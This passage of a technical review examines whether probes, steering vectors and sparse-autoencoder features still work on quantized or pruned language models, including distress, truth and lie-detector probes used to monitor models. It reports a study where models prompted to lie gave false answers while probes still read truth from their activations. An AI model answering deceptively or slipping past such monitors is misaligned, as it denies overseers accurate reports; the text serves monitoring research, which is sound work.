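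A third probe, which read the kind of task the user had set, served as a control. Every task appeared once with each style of rejection, so the task did not predict how much distress the conversation would produce. If quantization lowered the accuracy of the distress probe and the control by the same amount, the likely cause would be general damage to the activations. A drop in the distress probe alone would suggest an effect specific to distress.

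All three were linear classifiers that read the residual stream at layer 18, averaged over the tokens of a reply. The researcher ran 2,820 conversations written by the 16-bit model through every copy without generating new text, which produced 12,591 activation vectors per copy. Because the text was the same, any difference between the copies' vectors came from the weights.

| Probe | AUROC at 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
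|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.936 |
| Distress | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.745 |
| Task (control) | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

At 8 and 4 bits, no AUROC moved by more than 0.007. Accuracy, which unlike AUROC can change when all the scores shift equally, also barely moved. The exit probe's accuracy changed by −0.001 at 8 bits and +0.004 at 4 bits. For the distress probe, the registered measure was the change in its accuracy minus the change in the control's, which was +0.001 at 8 bits and +0.010 at 4 bits. The study was large enough to detect changes of 0.012 to 0.05, depending on the comparison, so it could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points but probably not a loss of five.

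(In earlier calibration, the exit probe scored 0.950 on conversations that it had not seen in training. The 0.987 in the table probably includes some that it had. This inflates the starting figure but does not spoil the comparison, since every copy processed the same conversations.)

Most of the structure remained even in the 3-bit copy, which had stopped working as a chat model, with a share of invalid replies 63 percentage points higher than the original's. The exit probe lost 15 points of accuracy but only 0.05 of AUROC, so most of the damage was a shift shared across its scores. The control lost nothing, so the researcher concluded that the representation of distress is more fragile than that of the topic. The distress probe was the weakest to begin with and had less margin to lose, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the exit probe started level with the control and still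 dropped.

A quantizer more careful than RTN would probably do no worse. But the experiment covers only one 4-billion-parameter model, and its AUROC figures come from text that the full-precision model wrote. A probe monitoring a quantized model in use would instead read activations on the quantized model's own text.

### Movement along an intact direction

The same study found that quantization did make a difference on that text. The researcher had each copy hold 600 of its own conversations with the hostile user and measured where its activations lay along two directions at the last turn. The first, a distress direction, was the average activation on text that expresses distress minus the average on text that does not. The second pointed from other characters the model can play toward its default assistant persona.

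At 4 bits, the activations in the residual stream shifted from the original model's by a raw distance of 0.53 towards distress and 0.80 away from the assistant persona. At 8 bits, the shift along the distress direction was indistinguishable from chance, and the activations moved 0.13 towards the assistant persona. The judge model's frustration score also rose by 1.36 at 4 bits. About half of that rise was associated with longer and more repetitive replies, and the remaining 0.61 was not statistically significant.

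Most of the shift came from differences in the text the copies had written. A chat model processes its earlier replies at each new turn, so a reply that sounds slightly more upset makes the next one more likely to sound upset too. When the copies processed the 16-bit model's conversations instead of their own, the 4-bit shifts shrank to 0.14 towards distress and 0.25 away from the assistant persona, about a quarter and a third of their former sizes, respectively.

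The researcher measured how far the activations shifted along 32 random directions and the control probe's direction, to check whether the distress shift of 0.14 was unusually large. On the fixed text, the largest random shift was 0.18 and the control's was 0.13, so the distress shift was not unusual. The assistant shift was 1.4 times the largest random one. On the copies' own conversations, the distress shift was twice the largest random one and 5.9 times the average. The researcher added this check after the registered analysis, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the probe results.

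The assumption behind the calculation above holds for the distress direction. On identical text, rounding error moved the activations along it about as much as along any other direction. The assistant direction is a mild exception.

Both directions could have survived quantization despite the larger shifts on the copies' own text. If a 4-bit model writes more distressed replies, its activations should move further along an intact distress direction. Running the 4-bit copy's conversations through the 16-bit model would test this by showing whether the 16-bit model's activations lie equally far along the direction, but the study did not include that comparison. It did find that repeated runs of the same conversation were no more scattered along the distress direction at 4 bits than at 16, which counts against quantization simply making the internal state noisier.

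Research on refusal also suggests caution in interpreting such shifts. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding moved two chat models along the direction that governs whether they refuse a request. Other altered copies of the models, whose behaviour had not changed, also moved along this direction, so the shift did not predict a change in refusals.

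### Probes for truth

Researchers have probed quantized models for truth more often than for any other property. Of these studies, *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of model sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. It compares 16-bit Llama, Mistral and Qwen chat models with 4-bit copies made by AWQ and GPTQ, and with 2-bit copies made by AQLM, which stores each small group of weights as a sum of entries from learned tables.

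They first asked the models to label statements as true or false. The statements covered six topics, such as which countries cities are in, the symbols of chemical elements and the meanings of Spanish words. Some were plain assertions, some contained "not", and some joined two assertions with "and" or "or". These are some of the accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | Version | Plain | With "not" | With "and" |
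|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 97 | 93 | 95 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 97 | 93 | 95 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| | 2-bit AQLM, better copy | 85 | 92 | 91 |
| | 2-bit AQLM, worse copy | 68 | 49 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16-bit | 96 | 93 | 92 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 96 | 93 | 93 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 94 | 90 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16-bit | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| | 2-bit AQLM | 97 | 95 | 93 |

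The 4-bit copies mostly kept within a few points of the originals, and the 70-billion-parameter model did well even at 2 bits. The exception is Qwen2.5-14B under AWQ, which lost 18 points on statements with "and" while the GPTQ copy lost none. Fu and colleagues do not single this case out. It may reflect a fault in one published file more than anything general about AWQ, but it shows that "4-bit" alone does not guarantee a faithful copy. (Statements with "or" are less informative, because most of the smaller models were not far above chance on them at any precision.)

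For each layer, Fu and colleagues also recorded the residual stream at the last token before the model's answer and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate true statements from false ones. They trained it on five of the six topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this with each topic held out in turn. A classifier that had learned only facts about cities would fail on chemical symbols, so success in this test suggests that the activations contain a general direction for truth.

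In Llama-3.1-8B, probing accuracy rose steeply between the early and middle layers and then levelled off near 100%. The curve for the 4-bit AWQ copy was nearly the same. It was also nearly the same under four prompts, one that told the model to be truthful and three that told it to give false answers.

This is good evidence that truth remains linearly readable at 4 bits, though the test is less demanding than the Qwen3 experiment. Fu and colleagues appear to have trained a new classifier for each copy, so the truth direction could have changed without affecting the result. Accuracy near 100% would also make a partial loss hard to see. Their other measure, which has no such ceiling, divides the variance between the averages of the true and false statements by the variance within each group, so it falls if the two groups move closer together or spread out. The original model scored highest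 on this measure, so quantization did reduce the separation between true and false statements, even though the probe accuracies didn't show it. Fu and colleagues report those accuracies for the Llama model and its AWQ copy, but not for the Qwen copy that lost 18 points.

The paper's title refers to experiments in which Fu and colleagues put 18 different instructions before the true-or-false question. Six asked for honesty, six were neutral, and six encouraged lying, for example by telling the model that it is a dishonest assistant that always lies. The last kind often led quantized models to give false answers, even though the probes could still read the truth from their activations. Fu and colleagues present this in the abstract as a weakness of quantized models, but they report in the body that such prompts undermine truthful answers at full precision, 4 bits and 2 bits alike.

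The 16-bit models therefore also give false answers when told to lie, and these experiments do not show that quantization causes them. A model that answers falsely when told to is arguably following its instructions. The experiments do establish that the original model's answers differ from what a probe can read in its activations, and that this gap remains in the 4-bit copy.

Without such instructions, quantization made answers slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o judged 67.8% of Llama-2-13B's free-form answers truthful at 16 bits, 64.7% under AWQ and 64.4% under GPTQ. A decoding method called DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of earlier and later layers, partly reversed the decline.

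Results on lie detectors support the same conclusion. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that its detectors had the same AUROC with a 4-bit base model as with a 16-bit one, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) also combined linear probes with quantization. They trained probes to read the complexity of code from a model's activations, and used the probes' accuracy to estimate how well the model would detect security flaws after fine-tuning and compression. This does not test whether a probe trained on the original model also works on a quantized copy.

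In their tests on three collections of code, 8-bit quantization lowered the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma by at most one percentage point, while 4-bit quantization lowered it by 10, 19 and 22 points. BERT lost less than one point at 4 bits on the same collections. The claim that representations survive down to 4 bits therefore applies only to 4-bit copies that still work, and researchers have to check that first for a small model on a specialised task.

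### Steering vectors

Researchers can also use a direction to change what a model does. In activation steering, they might subtract the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive texts. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model generates text makes its output more positive. This tests more than a probe does, because a direction can steer the model only if the later layers respond to it.

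Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed such vectors from the same texts in the 16-bit, 8-bit and NF4 versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the 16-bit and 8-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998, or an angle of about 4 to 8 degrees. Between the 16-bit and NF4 vectors, it was 0.945 to 0.990, or about 8 to 19 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest NF4 similarities and Gemma-2-9B the highest.

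Timkey and van Schijndel showed that large outliers can make cosine similarity misleading. This is less of a problem here because an outlier with nearly the same value in both sets of texts mostly cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

The same subtraction also makes this test lenient. It removes any constant shift that rounding adds to every token, and averaging over many texts removes most of the noise that varies from token to token. Only error that differs systematically between positive and negative texts is left to change the vector's direction. Two steering vectors can therefore have a cosine of 0.99 even when the activations that a monitoring probe reads on any single token differ much more.

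The vectors also continued to work. Bhandari and Wade set the steering strength in each copy so that it changed the sentiment of the output by the same amount, then measured how much steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaged over three models, the drop was 1.0 percentage point smaller at 8 bits than at 16 bits, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger. That interval lies within the 3-point margin they had chosen in advance as negligible. For NF4, the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 larger, which is too wide to show whether the difference was within that margin.

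Steering also changed the length of the models' reasoning. At every precision, increasing the strength in one direction gradually lengthened the output, while steering in the other direction shortened it by at most 12 to 30% before the replies became empty. Quantization had little effect on this asymmetry or on the strength at which steering broke down.

A steering vector can keep its direction under quantization even when the model's performance drops. Mistral-7B's steering vectors stayed close to the original ones, but the share of mathematics problems it solved without steering fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 48.0% at 8 bits and 36.5% in NF4.

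Bhandari and Wade computed a new vector for each copy, so they did not test whether a vector from one copy can be reused in another. Makarov (2026) tested this in *One Vector or Many?* by steering two models of about 2 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, away from toxic language. He studied both the simple difference of averages and a method that sorts toxic and non-toxic activations into 32 clusters each, then steers every token mainly according to its nearest clusters. Quantization could disrupt the cluster method in more ways, since it might move the clusters, change how they pair up or assign a token to the wrong one.

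When Makarov refitted steering methods of this kind on the NF4 models, the average shift they applied to the activations changed by 11 to 13% of its length, about as much as the simple vector did. The shift changed far less under 8-bit quantization. If the NF4 change were entirely perpendicular to the original shift, it would rotate the shift by about 7 degrees, which agrees with the better figures of Bhandari and Wade.

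Makarov then applied the 32-cluster method, fitted at full precision, to the NF4 models without changing it. Toxicity was not significantly higher than with the refitted version, and his 95% intervals rule out an increase larger than 14% of the toxicity that remained after steering with the simple vector. Under both 8-bit and NF4 quantization, the clustered method still removed 88 to 92% of the toxicity that the same quantized model produced without steering. He also cites 2025 work by Chhabra and Khalili in which the refusal direction stayed nearly parallel to the original at 8 bits.

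Makarov's result is the closest steering equivalent to a frozen probe, and it concerns NF4, a widely used quantizer. However, NF4 alone made the unsteered Granite model more toxic, and possibly Gemma too, so steering had more toxicity to remove. As with Qwen3's distressed conversations, the quantized model's behaviour changed, but the direction that controls it stayed usable.

### Counting neurons

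Probes and steering vectors test only properties chosen in advance. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) looked for broader signs of damage among a model's neurons, which they define as the individual values in a layer's feed-forward part just after the activation function. They studied Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, OPT-6.7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, each at 16 bits, in LLM.int8() and in NF4. For most analyses, they examined only the first, middle and last layers to save computation.

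They first counted dead neurons, which stay at or near zero on every text in a dataset. Quantization barely changed how many there were. In OPT's first layer, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% in NF4. In Phi-2's first layer, the figures were 21.51%, 21.52% and 21.46%. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models had almost no dead neurons at any precision.

Next, they counted salient neurons, the ones that contribute most to an answer. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, which divides credit for a prediction among the parts of a network. The method adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each part as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the real text. A neuron was salient if its score exceeded 70% of the highest score in its layer. These are the totals over the three layers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

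| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 974 | 1,135 | 1,166 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,281 | 1,317 | 1,371 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

In NF4, the number of salient neurons rose by 20% in Phi-2, fell by 25% in Mistral, and changed less in the other models. Singh and Sajjad suggest that quantization makes small models rely on more neurons and large models on fewer. The evidence for this is weak, because they tested only five models and acknowledge that Llama-2-7B is an exception. The drop in Mistral's first layer was proportionally larger than the drop in its total, from 513 salient neurons to 142.

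Finally, they counted redundant pairs, neurons whose activations have an absolute correlation above 0.8. They reasoned that rounding might make different neurons behave alike. In Llama-2-7B, the count rose modestly from 21,644 pairs at 16 bits to 24,124 at 8 bits and 23,315 in NF4. In Phi-2, it fell from 907,352 to 748,867 at 8 bits and 781,583 in NF4. In both models, the 8-bit count differed more from the original than the 4-bit count did, possibly because LLM.int8() also rounds activations. Phi-2 also lost 17 points of accuracy on film reviews at 8 bits, one of the largest losses in the study.

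Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change that would discourage the use of quantized models. Their figures rule out some kinds of gross damage, such as a wave of dead neurons, but cannot show that the internal structure stayed the same, because a count does not identify the neurons in it. Llama-2-7B had 1,281 salient neurons before quantization and 1,371 in NF4, and the totals could be the same even if the two sets had no neuron in common. They already had the data to check this by listing the salient neurons in each copy and measuring the overlap.

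### Frozen sparse autoencoders

An SAE tries to account for nearly all of the activation vector, far more than a probe does. In mid-2026, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* tested frozen SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The SAEs were public ones for the 16-bit models, at layer 17 of the smaller model and layer 24 of the larger. The author quantized both models with LLM.int8() and NF4 and ran them on 200,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

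The main measure was the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the sum of the squared differences between the activations and the SAE's reconstructions, divided by the total variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average vector would score 1.

| Model | Version | FVU | Change in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16-bit | 0.0035 | |
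| | 8-bit | 0.0038 | +0.55% |
| | NF4 | 0.0038 | +1.99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16-bit | 0.0042 | |
| | 8-bit | 0.0041 | −0.30% |
| | NF4 | 0.0044 | +2.69% |

The SAEs left less than 0.5% of the variance unexplained at every precision. The rise in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.0035 to 0.0038 is tiny but probably real, because using 500,000 tokens instead of 200,000 changed the FVU by no more than 0.0001. The log-loss rose more noticeably. For a model with a log-loss of 2.5, a 2.7% increase would raise perplexity by about 7%.

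The SAE reconstructed the quantized model's activations about as well as the originals, even though quantization changed the activations at that layer by more than the SAE's own reconstruction error. The author divided the size of the change by the size of the SAE's error on the original model and found ratios between 1.10 and 1.87. If the ratios had been far below 1, the FVU could have stayed flat simply because the change was too small to affect the SAE's reconstruction.

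The author concludes that developers may not need to train new SAEs for every quantized version of a model, which would save a good deal of money. This goes a little beyond the evidence. The FVU compares each reconstruction with the quantized model's activation, not the original model's, and an SAE can reconstruct a vector well without using the same features it used on the original model. The author also says that good reconstruction is necessary for finding the right features but doesn't prove that the SAE has found them, and proposes comparing the features themselves next.

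## The case that features change while perplexity does not

Duan's June 2026 paper compares SAE features one at a time and finds that many change at precisions where perplexity barely rises, or even falls. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* evaluated frozen SAEs only by their reconstructions.

### Comparing each feature with itself

Duan ran the same text through a full-precision model and a copy quantized with round-to-nearest (RTN), then passed both sets of activations through one frozen SAE. This gives each feature two lists of activation strengths, one per model, with an entry for every token. The feature's score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. A feature counts as surviving if its score is above 0.9, degraded from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged below 0.5.

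Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 4 on five tokens in the original model. These are three ways it might behave in a quantized copy.

| Strengths in the copy | Correlation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 | 1.00 | Survived |
| 0, 2, 6, 0, 2 | 0.87 | Degraded |
| 3, 0, 2, 0, 4 | 0.49 | Damaged |

In the first row, the feature is half as strong as before, but it counts as surviving because correlation ignores scale. However, a monitor that raises an alarm when the strength exceeds 3.5 would miss both tokens.

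Duan tested Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and Gemma-2-2B. The tests used about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The SAEs read the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia and layer 12 of Gemma. Duan counted only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, which left 5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma.

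| Bits | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Feature survival declines steadily as precision falls. On Gemma, no features were damaged at 6 bits, 5.9% were at 5 bits, and 54.7% were at 4 bits. Most of the features that fail are blurred, not lost. Duan argues that blurring is still a problem, because a feature with a correlation of 0.7 is no longer the one that researchers labelled on the original model, and nothing warns them of this when they reuse the label.

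The paper's main example is the 7-bit copy of Gemma. Its perplexity is lower than the original's (432.6 against 458.5), yet 18.7% of its features have degraded. Anyone choosing by perplexity would pick it over the 8-bit copy, even though almost every feature survives in the 8-bit copy.

Duan checked whether something had gone wrong at 7 bits. Perplexity fell by 6.3 to 6.7% on each of five text samples. The relative error in the weights was 2.4%, between 1.2% at 8 bits and 4.9% at 6 bits, and the change in the model's outputs was also between its 8-bit and 6-bit values. The copy therefore seems to be a normal 7-bit model. Duan suggests but does not show that the rounding acts as mild regularization, a small disturbance that helps prediction.

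In these experiments, perplexity is a good guide to whether features survive at 8 and 4 bits, the precisions people use most. It hardly changes at 8 bits, where the features survive, and rises sharply at 4 bits, where most do not. Features change without a matching change in perplexity at 7 bits, and on Gemma at 6.

Averages can also hide changes in a model's answers. If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, they may have as few as 40 correct answers in common. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) measured this overlap for models quantized to between 8 and 2 bits, and found that moderate quantization changes a model's behaviour in ways that accuracy and perplexity do not capture.

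### Which features survive

Duan predicted which features would survive at 6 bits using a logistic regression on four statistics from the full-precision model: how rarely a feature fires, its average strength, its peak strength, and how concentrated its activity is. In cross-validation, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.92 on one model and 0.97 on the other. A researcher could therefore estimate which features are at risk before quantizing, at least for this quantizer.

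A feature's peak strength is the best single predictor of whether it keeps its pattern. Duan's explanation is that rounding disturbs strong and weak features alike, so only features whose signal is large compared with the disturbance keep their patterns.

Judging by the regression coefficients, however, rarity seems to matter most. Its coefficient is the largest, at 4.5 on Pythia and 17.8 on Gemma, compared with 1.7 and 4.1 for peak strength. The sign is positive, so rarer features survive better. But each coefficient describes the effect of one statistic with the others held fixed, and these statistics are closely related. If two features have the same average strength over all tokens, but one is active on 1% of them and the other on 10%, the rarer feature must be ten times as strong when it fires. If the regression uses this kind of average, much of the apparent effect of rarity may be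 due to strength.

When no other variable was held fixed, frequent features still failed more often than rare ones, but the difference was small compared with the effect of peak strength. Duan concludes only that rare features are not more fragile, and may be somewhat less so. This would be good news for safety researchers, who often look for features that seldom fire, but the experiment did not test the rarest features. Its 0.1% cutoff excluded 56% of the features in Gemma's SAE and 83% of those in Pythia's.

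### The threshold and the layer

The survival figures hardly depend on the sample of text. For Pythia at 6 bits, survival stayed between 60.7 and 62.8% as Duan increased the text from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and between 63.0 and 64.4% on three random samples of 100,000 tokens. Comparing the full-precision model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature, so the procedure itself does not introduce differences.

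The choice of threshold matters much more. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features survive with a threshold of 0.8, but only 44% survive with a threshold of 0.95. Gemma's median correlation at 7 bits was 0.950, so raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would increase the share of failing features from 18.7% to about half. The correlations would be the same, so the finding that 18.7% of features degrade depends partly on the threshold Duan chose.

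The layer matters more still. Duan repeated the Pythia experiment at layer 2.

| Bits | Surviving at layer 2 | Surviving at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 100% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 99.95% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 38.0% |

Duan treats this as confirmation that the result is not specific to one layer. Fewer features survive at lower precision in both layers, but at 6 bits more than a third fail at layer 4 and almost none at layer 2. Some difference is expected because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. But a researcher who looked only at layer 2 would have concluded that features survive very well, even though the model's perplexity had risen by 15%. For Gemma, Duan reports only one layer.

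### Removing weights instead of rounding them

Pruning saves memory by setting some weights to zero. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest ones. Duan found the amount of pruning that raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did, then compared which features failed. That amount was 17.5% of the weights in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma.

Largely the same features failed under rounding and pruning. The number that failed under both methods, divided by the number that failed under at least one, was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. If the two methods had affected features independently, the figures would have been about 0.24 and 0.37. Gemma's 0.79 is practically the maximum possible, because more features failed under pruning than under rounding (61.4% against 48.7%). Almost every feature that failed under rounding must therefore also have failed under pruning.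 When Duan ranked all features by how much each method had changed them, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in both models.

These two very different operations damage the same features, so the vulnerability probably lies in the features themselves. This supports Duan's account of signal strength. It also suggests that any disturbance of similar size, not just quantization, might do the same damage.

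Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, had already reported that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. They pruned up to 60% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models instead of reusing a frozen one. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction and one in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

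After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because they rely on weights that many features share.

Rare features may instead match more often because the SAEs started from the same random values. When two SAEs were trained on the same unpruned model from different random values, fewer than 4% of their features matched, compared with 50 to 80% between SAEs trained on the original and lightly pruned models. That difference would be odd unless the cross-model pairs shared their starting values. The paper uses seed 0 for these comparisons, apparently for both SAEs. A feature that rarely fires receives few updates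 in training, so it could stay near its starting direction in both SAEs and match for that reason alone. Duan's frozen SAE avoids this problem, and rare features have a much smaller advantage there.

Borobia and colleagues also compared magnitude pruning with Wanda, which chooses the weights to remove by multiplying each weight's size by the typical size of its input. In Gemma 2 with 30% of weights removed, 79% of features survived under Wanda and 21% under magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3, Wanda also preserved more features (67% against 52%), even though it left the model with a much worse perplexity (822 against 333).

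In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and found that the original SAE, judged by reconstruction, performed only slightly worse than one trained on the pruned model. But when Borobia and colleagues removed half of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda, its perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, while the variance that Google's public SAE left unexplained rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Low unexplained variance is therefore weak evidence that a compressed Gemma 3 still has the same features or still works.

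### Gemma's unusually high perplexity

A perplexity of 459 is very poor for a model of Gemma's size, even before quantization. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy report perplexities on the same WikiText-2 collection of 10.8 for Gemma 3 1B, 7.4 for Gemma 3 4B and 10.2 for Llama 3.2 1B. They did not test Gemma-2-2B, but based on these figures it would probably score around 10.

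Duan attributes part of the gap to cutting the text into blocks of 256 tokens, because the model must predict the start of each block with almost no context. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that a sliding window usually lowers perplexity by giving each token more of the preceding text. With a window of 2,048 tokens, Duan's baseline dropped to 46, still several times the expected figure. Borobia and colleagues also used 256-token contexts and measured 410 for Gemma 2 2B, which they call anomalously high. But their Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7, less than twice its usual figure, so short contexts alone probably do not explain Gemma's result.

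One likely cause is a missing beginning-of-sequence token. Gemma's developers trained it on texts that open with this token, and the model works badly without it. In the Hugging Face thread *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, saishf asked why the company's public leaderboard rated Gemma 2 so low, and staff identified the likely cause as evaluations that did not begin with the token. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* lists adding it as the most important caveat for fine-tuning the first Gemma models. If most of Duan's blocks lacked the token, Gemma would have been running in a state that is rare in normal use.

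This weakens the claim that 7-bit rounding improves perplexity. The improvement is reproducible, but it is a drop of about 0.06 in a log-loss of 6.13, and the model is predicting far worse than it should. Rounding may have partly offset whatever was wrong with the set-up. It is unknown whether a properly run Gemma would also improve at 7 bits, and there is no particular reason to expect it.

The survival figures for Gemma may be affected too, since they come from the same 256-token blocks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that removing the opening token from Gemma 7B's input made its attention much smoother, and argues that the usual concentration of attention on that token limits how far a small change in one token spreads to others. Without that token, rounding errors might also spread further, so fewer features would survive than in normal use.

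Duan also reports that the 6-bit copy's perplexity improves by 3.5% under the sliding window while only 51.3% of features survive. The two numbers come from different set-ups, because Duan did not measure survival with the sliding window. In the set-up that produced the 51.3%, perplexity got worse by 4.0%.

The Pythia results more clearly support a weaker claim, that features can degrade even when perplexity rises only slightly. At 7 bits, Pythia's perplexity rose by 2.3%, an increase many people would accept, while 13.7% of its features at layer 4 degraded.

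### A coarser quantizer than people use

Duan simulated quantization by rounding the weights and converting them back to floating-point numbers. This is harmless, since it reproduces the rounding errors exactly. Using one scale for each output channel matters more, because it is coarser than most practical 4-bit methods, which give each small group of weights its own scale.

A rough comparison suggests that using smaller groups has about the same effect as adding one bit. At 4 bits, Duan's relative weight error on Gemma was 0.21. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, rounded Qwen2.5-1.5B in groups and had an error of 0.107, close to Duan's 0.100 at 5 bits. The perplexity results are similar. *FuTransformer* (2026) applied grouped 4-bit RTN to Llama-3.1-8B, which raised its perplexity by about 16% (0.99) to 7.23. In Duan's results, Gemma's perplexity rose by 46% at 4 bits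 and 18% at 5 bits. The models differ, and the two measures of weight error may not be identical, so this is only an estimate. If it is right, 4-bit RTN with ordinary groups corresponds to Duan's 5-bit row, where 28% of Gemma's features survived.

Better quantizers should preserve more features than this. *FuTransformer* found that RTN added an error of 10 to 13% to a single layer's output, while GPTQ added only 4.5 to 7%. By the last layer the accumulated errors were proportionally closer, at 36% and 26%. The Wanda results also suggest that methods that take activations into account, such as AWQ and GPTQ, could preserve many more features than methods that use only weights. But Duan did not measure feature survival under any of the common 4-bit methods, so we can't assume that the low figures in the 4-bit row apply to a model quantized with AWQ or NF4.

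### No test of what the features do

Correlation can show that a feature's activity has changed, but not whether the change affects the model's behaviour. Duan did not test this by steering the quantized model with any feature, or by removing one to see how the predictions changed. It therefore remains possible that degraded features can still steer the model, or that some surviving features have lost their effect.

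Borobia and colleagues ran a causal test on pruned models. They removed single features and measured how far the predictions moved, comparing the 100 features that best survived pruning with the 100 that survived worst. The two groups had almost identical effects, for example 0.695 and 0.696 in the unpruned Gemma 3. The paper concludes that survival does not predict causal importance. However, for each measurement they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, then compared the result with the untouched model. Their SAEs left 36 to 41% of the variance unexplained in the unpruned models, so most of the measured effect probably came from poor reconstruction, which is the same whichever feature is removed. This could easily have hidden a real difference between the groups.

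Bhandari and Wade's steering experiments come closer to a causal test under quantization, but they used differences of average activations, not SAE features. Bhandari and Wade also mention work by Chang and Yasin, who steered an 8-bit copy of Gemma-2-2B, one of Duan's two models, to answer factual questions, but without a matched full-precision comparison.

Duan names causal tests as the next step, and also warns that the survival rates may not hold for other model families, SAEs, layers, texts or quantizers. The layer 2 results support this warning.

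No one appears to have repeated the experiment. In September 2026, Varshney cited it as a case where an aggregate measure missed damage, and raised a related problem with studies that report preserved directions. Even two estimates of a direction from the same model differ somewhat, because each depends on a limited sample of prompts. A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how large that difference is.

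Varshney measured how much quantization rotates the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 8 bits, the quantized direction had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original, so it showed no sign of movement. At 4 bits the similarity was 0.965, an angle of about 15 degrees. Directions computed from two halves of the prompts, both run through the 4-bit model, had a similarity of 0.980 with each other. The 4-bit direction had therefore turned by more than sampling noise would explain, though it remained close to the original.

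This concern applies less to Duan's correlations, because the SAE's directions are fixed in advance and comparing the full-precision model with itself gives perfect agreement. But Varshney also reports another 2026 study by Duan, on probes. Across 840 comparisons between original and quantized models, the median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.006. Fine-tuning the models degraded the probes much more than quantizing the models did.

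## Why tests of the same model can disagree

Duan's two studies seem to contradict each other. In one, quantization barely changed how well probes worked, and in the other it degraded many SAE features. The wider disagreement over whether representations survive quantization is similar, and much of it comes from measurement. Researchers score different things, a few coordinates can dominate some of the scores, and "4-bit" covers quantizers with very different errors.

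### The same noise in a feature and in a probe

Suppose quantization adds noise to a feature, and the noise has nothing to do with how strong the feature originally was. Let r be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the feature's original strength across tokens. The correlation between the feature's strengths in the two models is then

1/√(1 + r).

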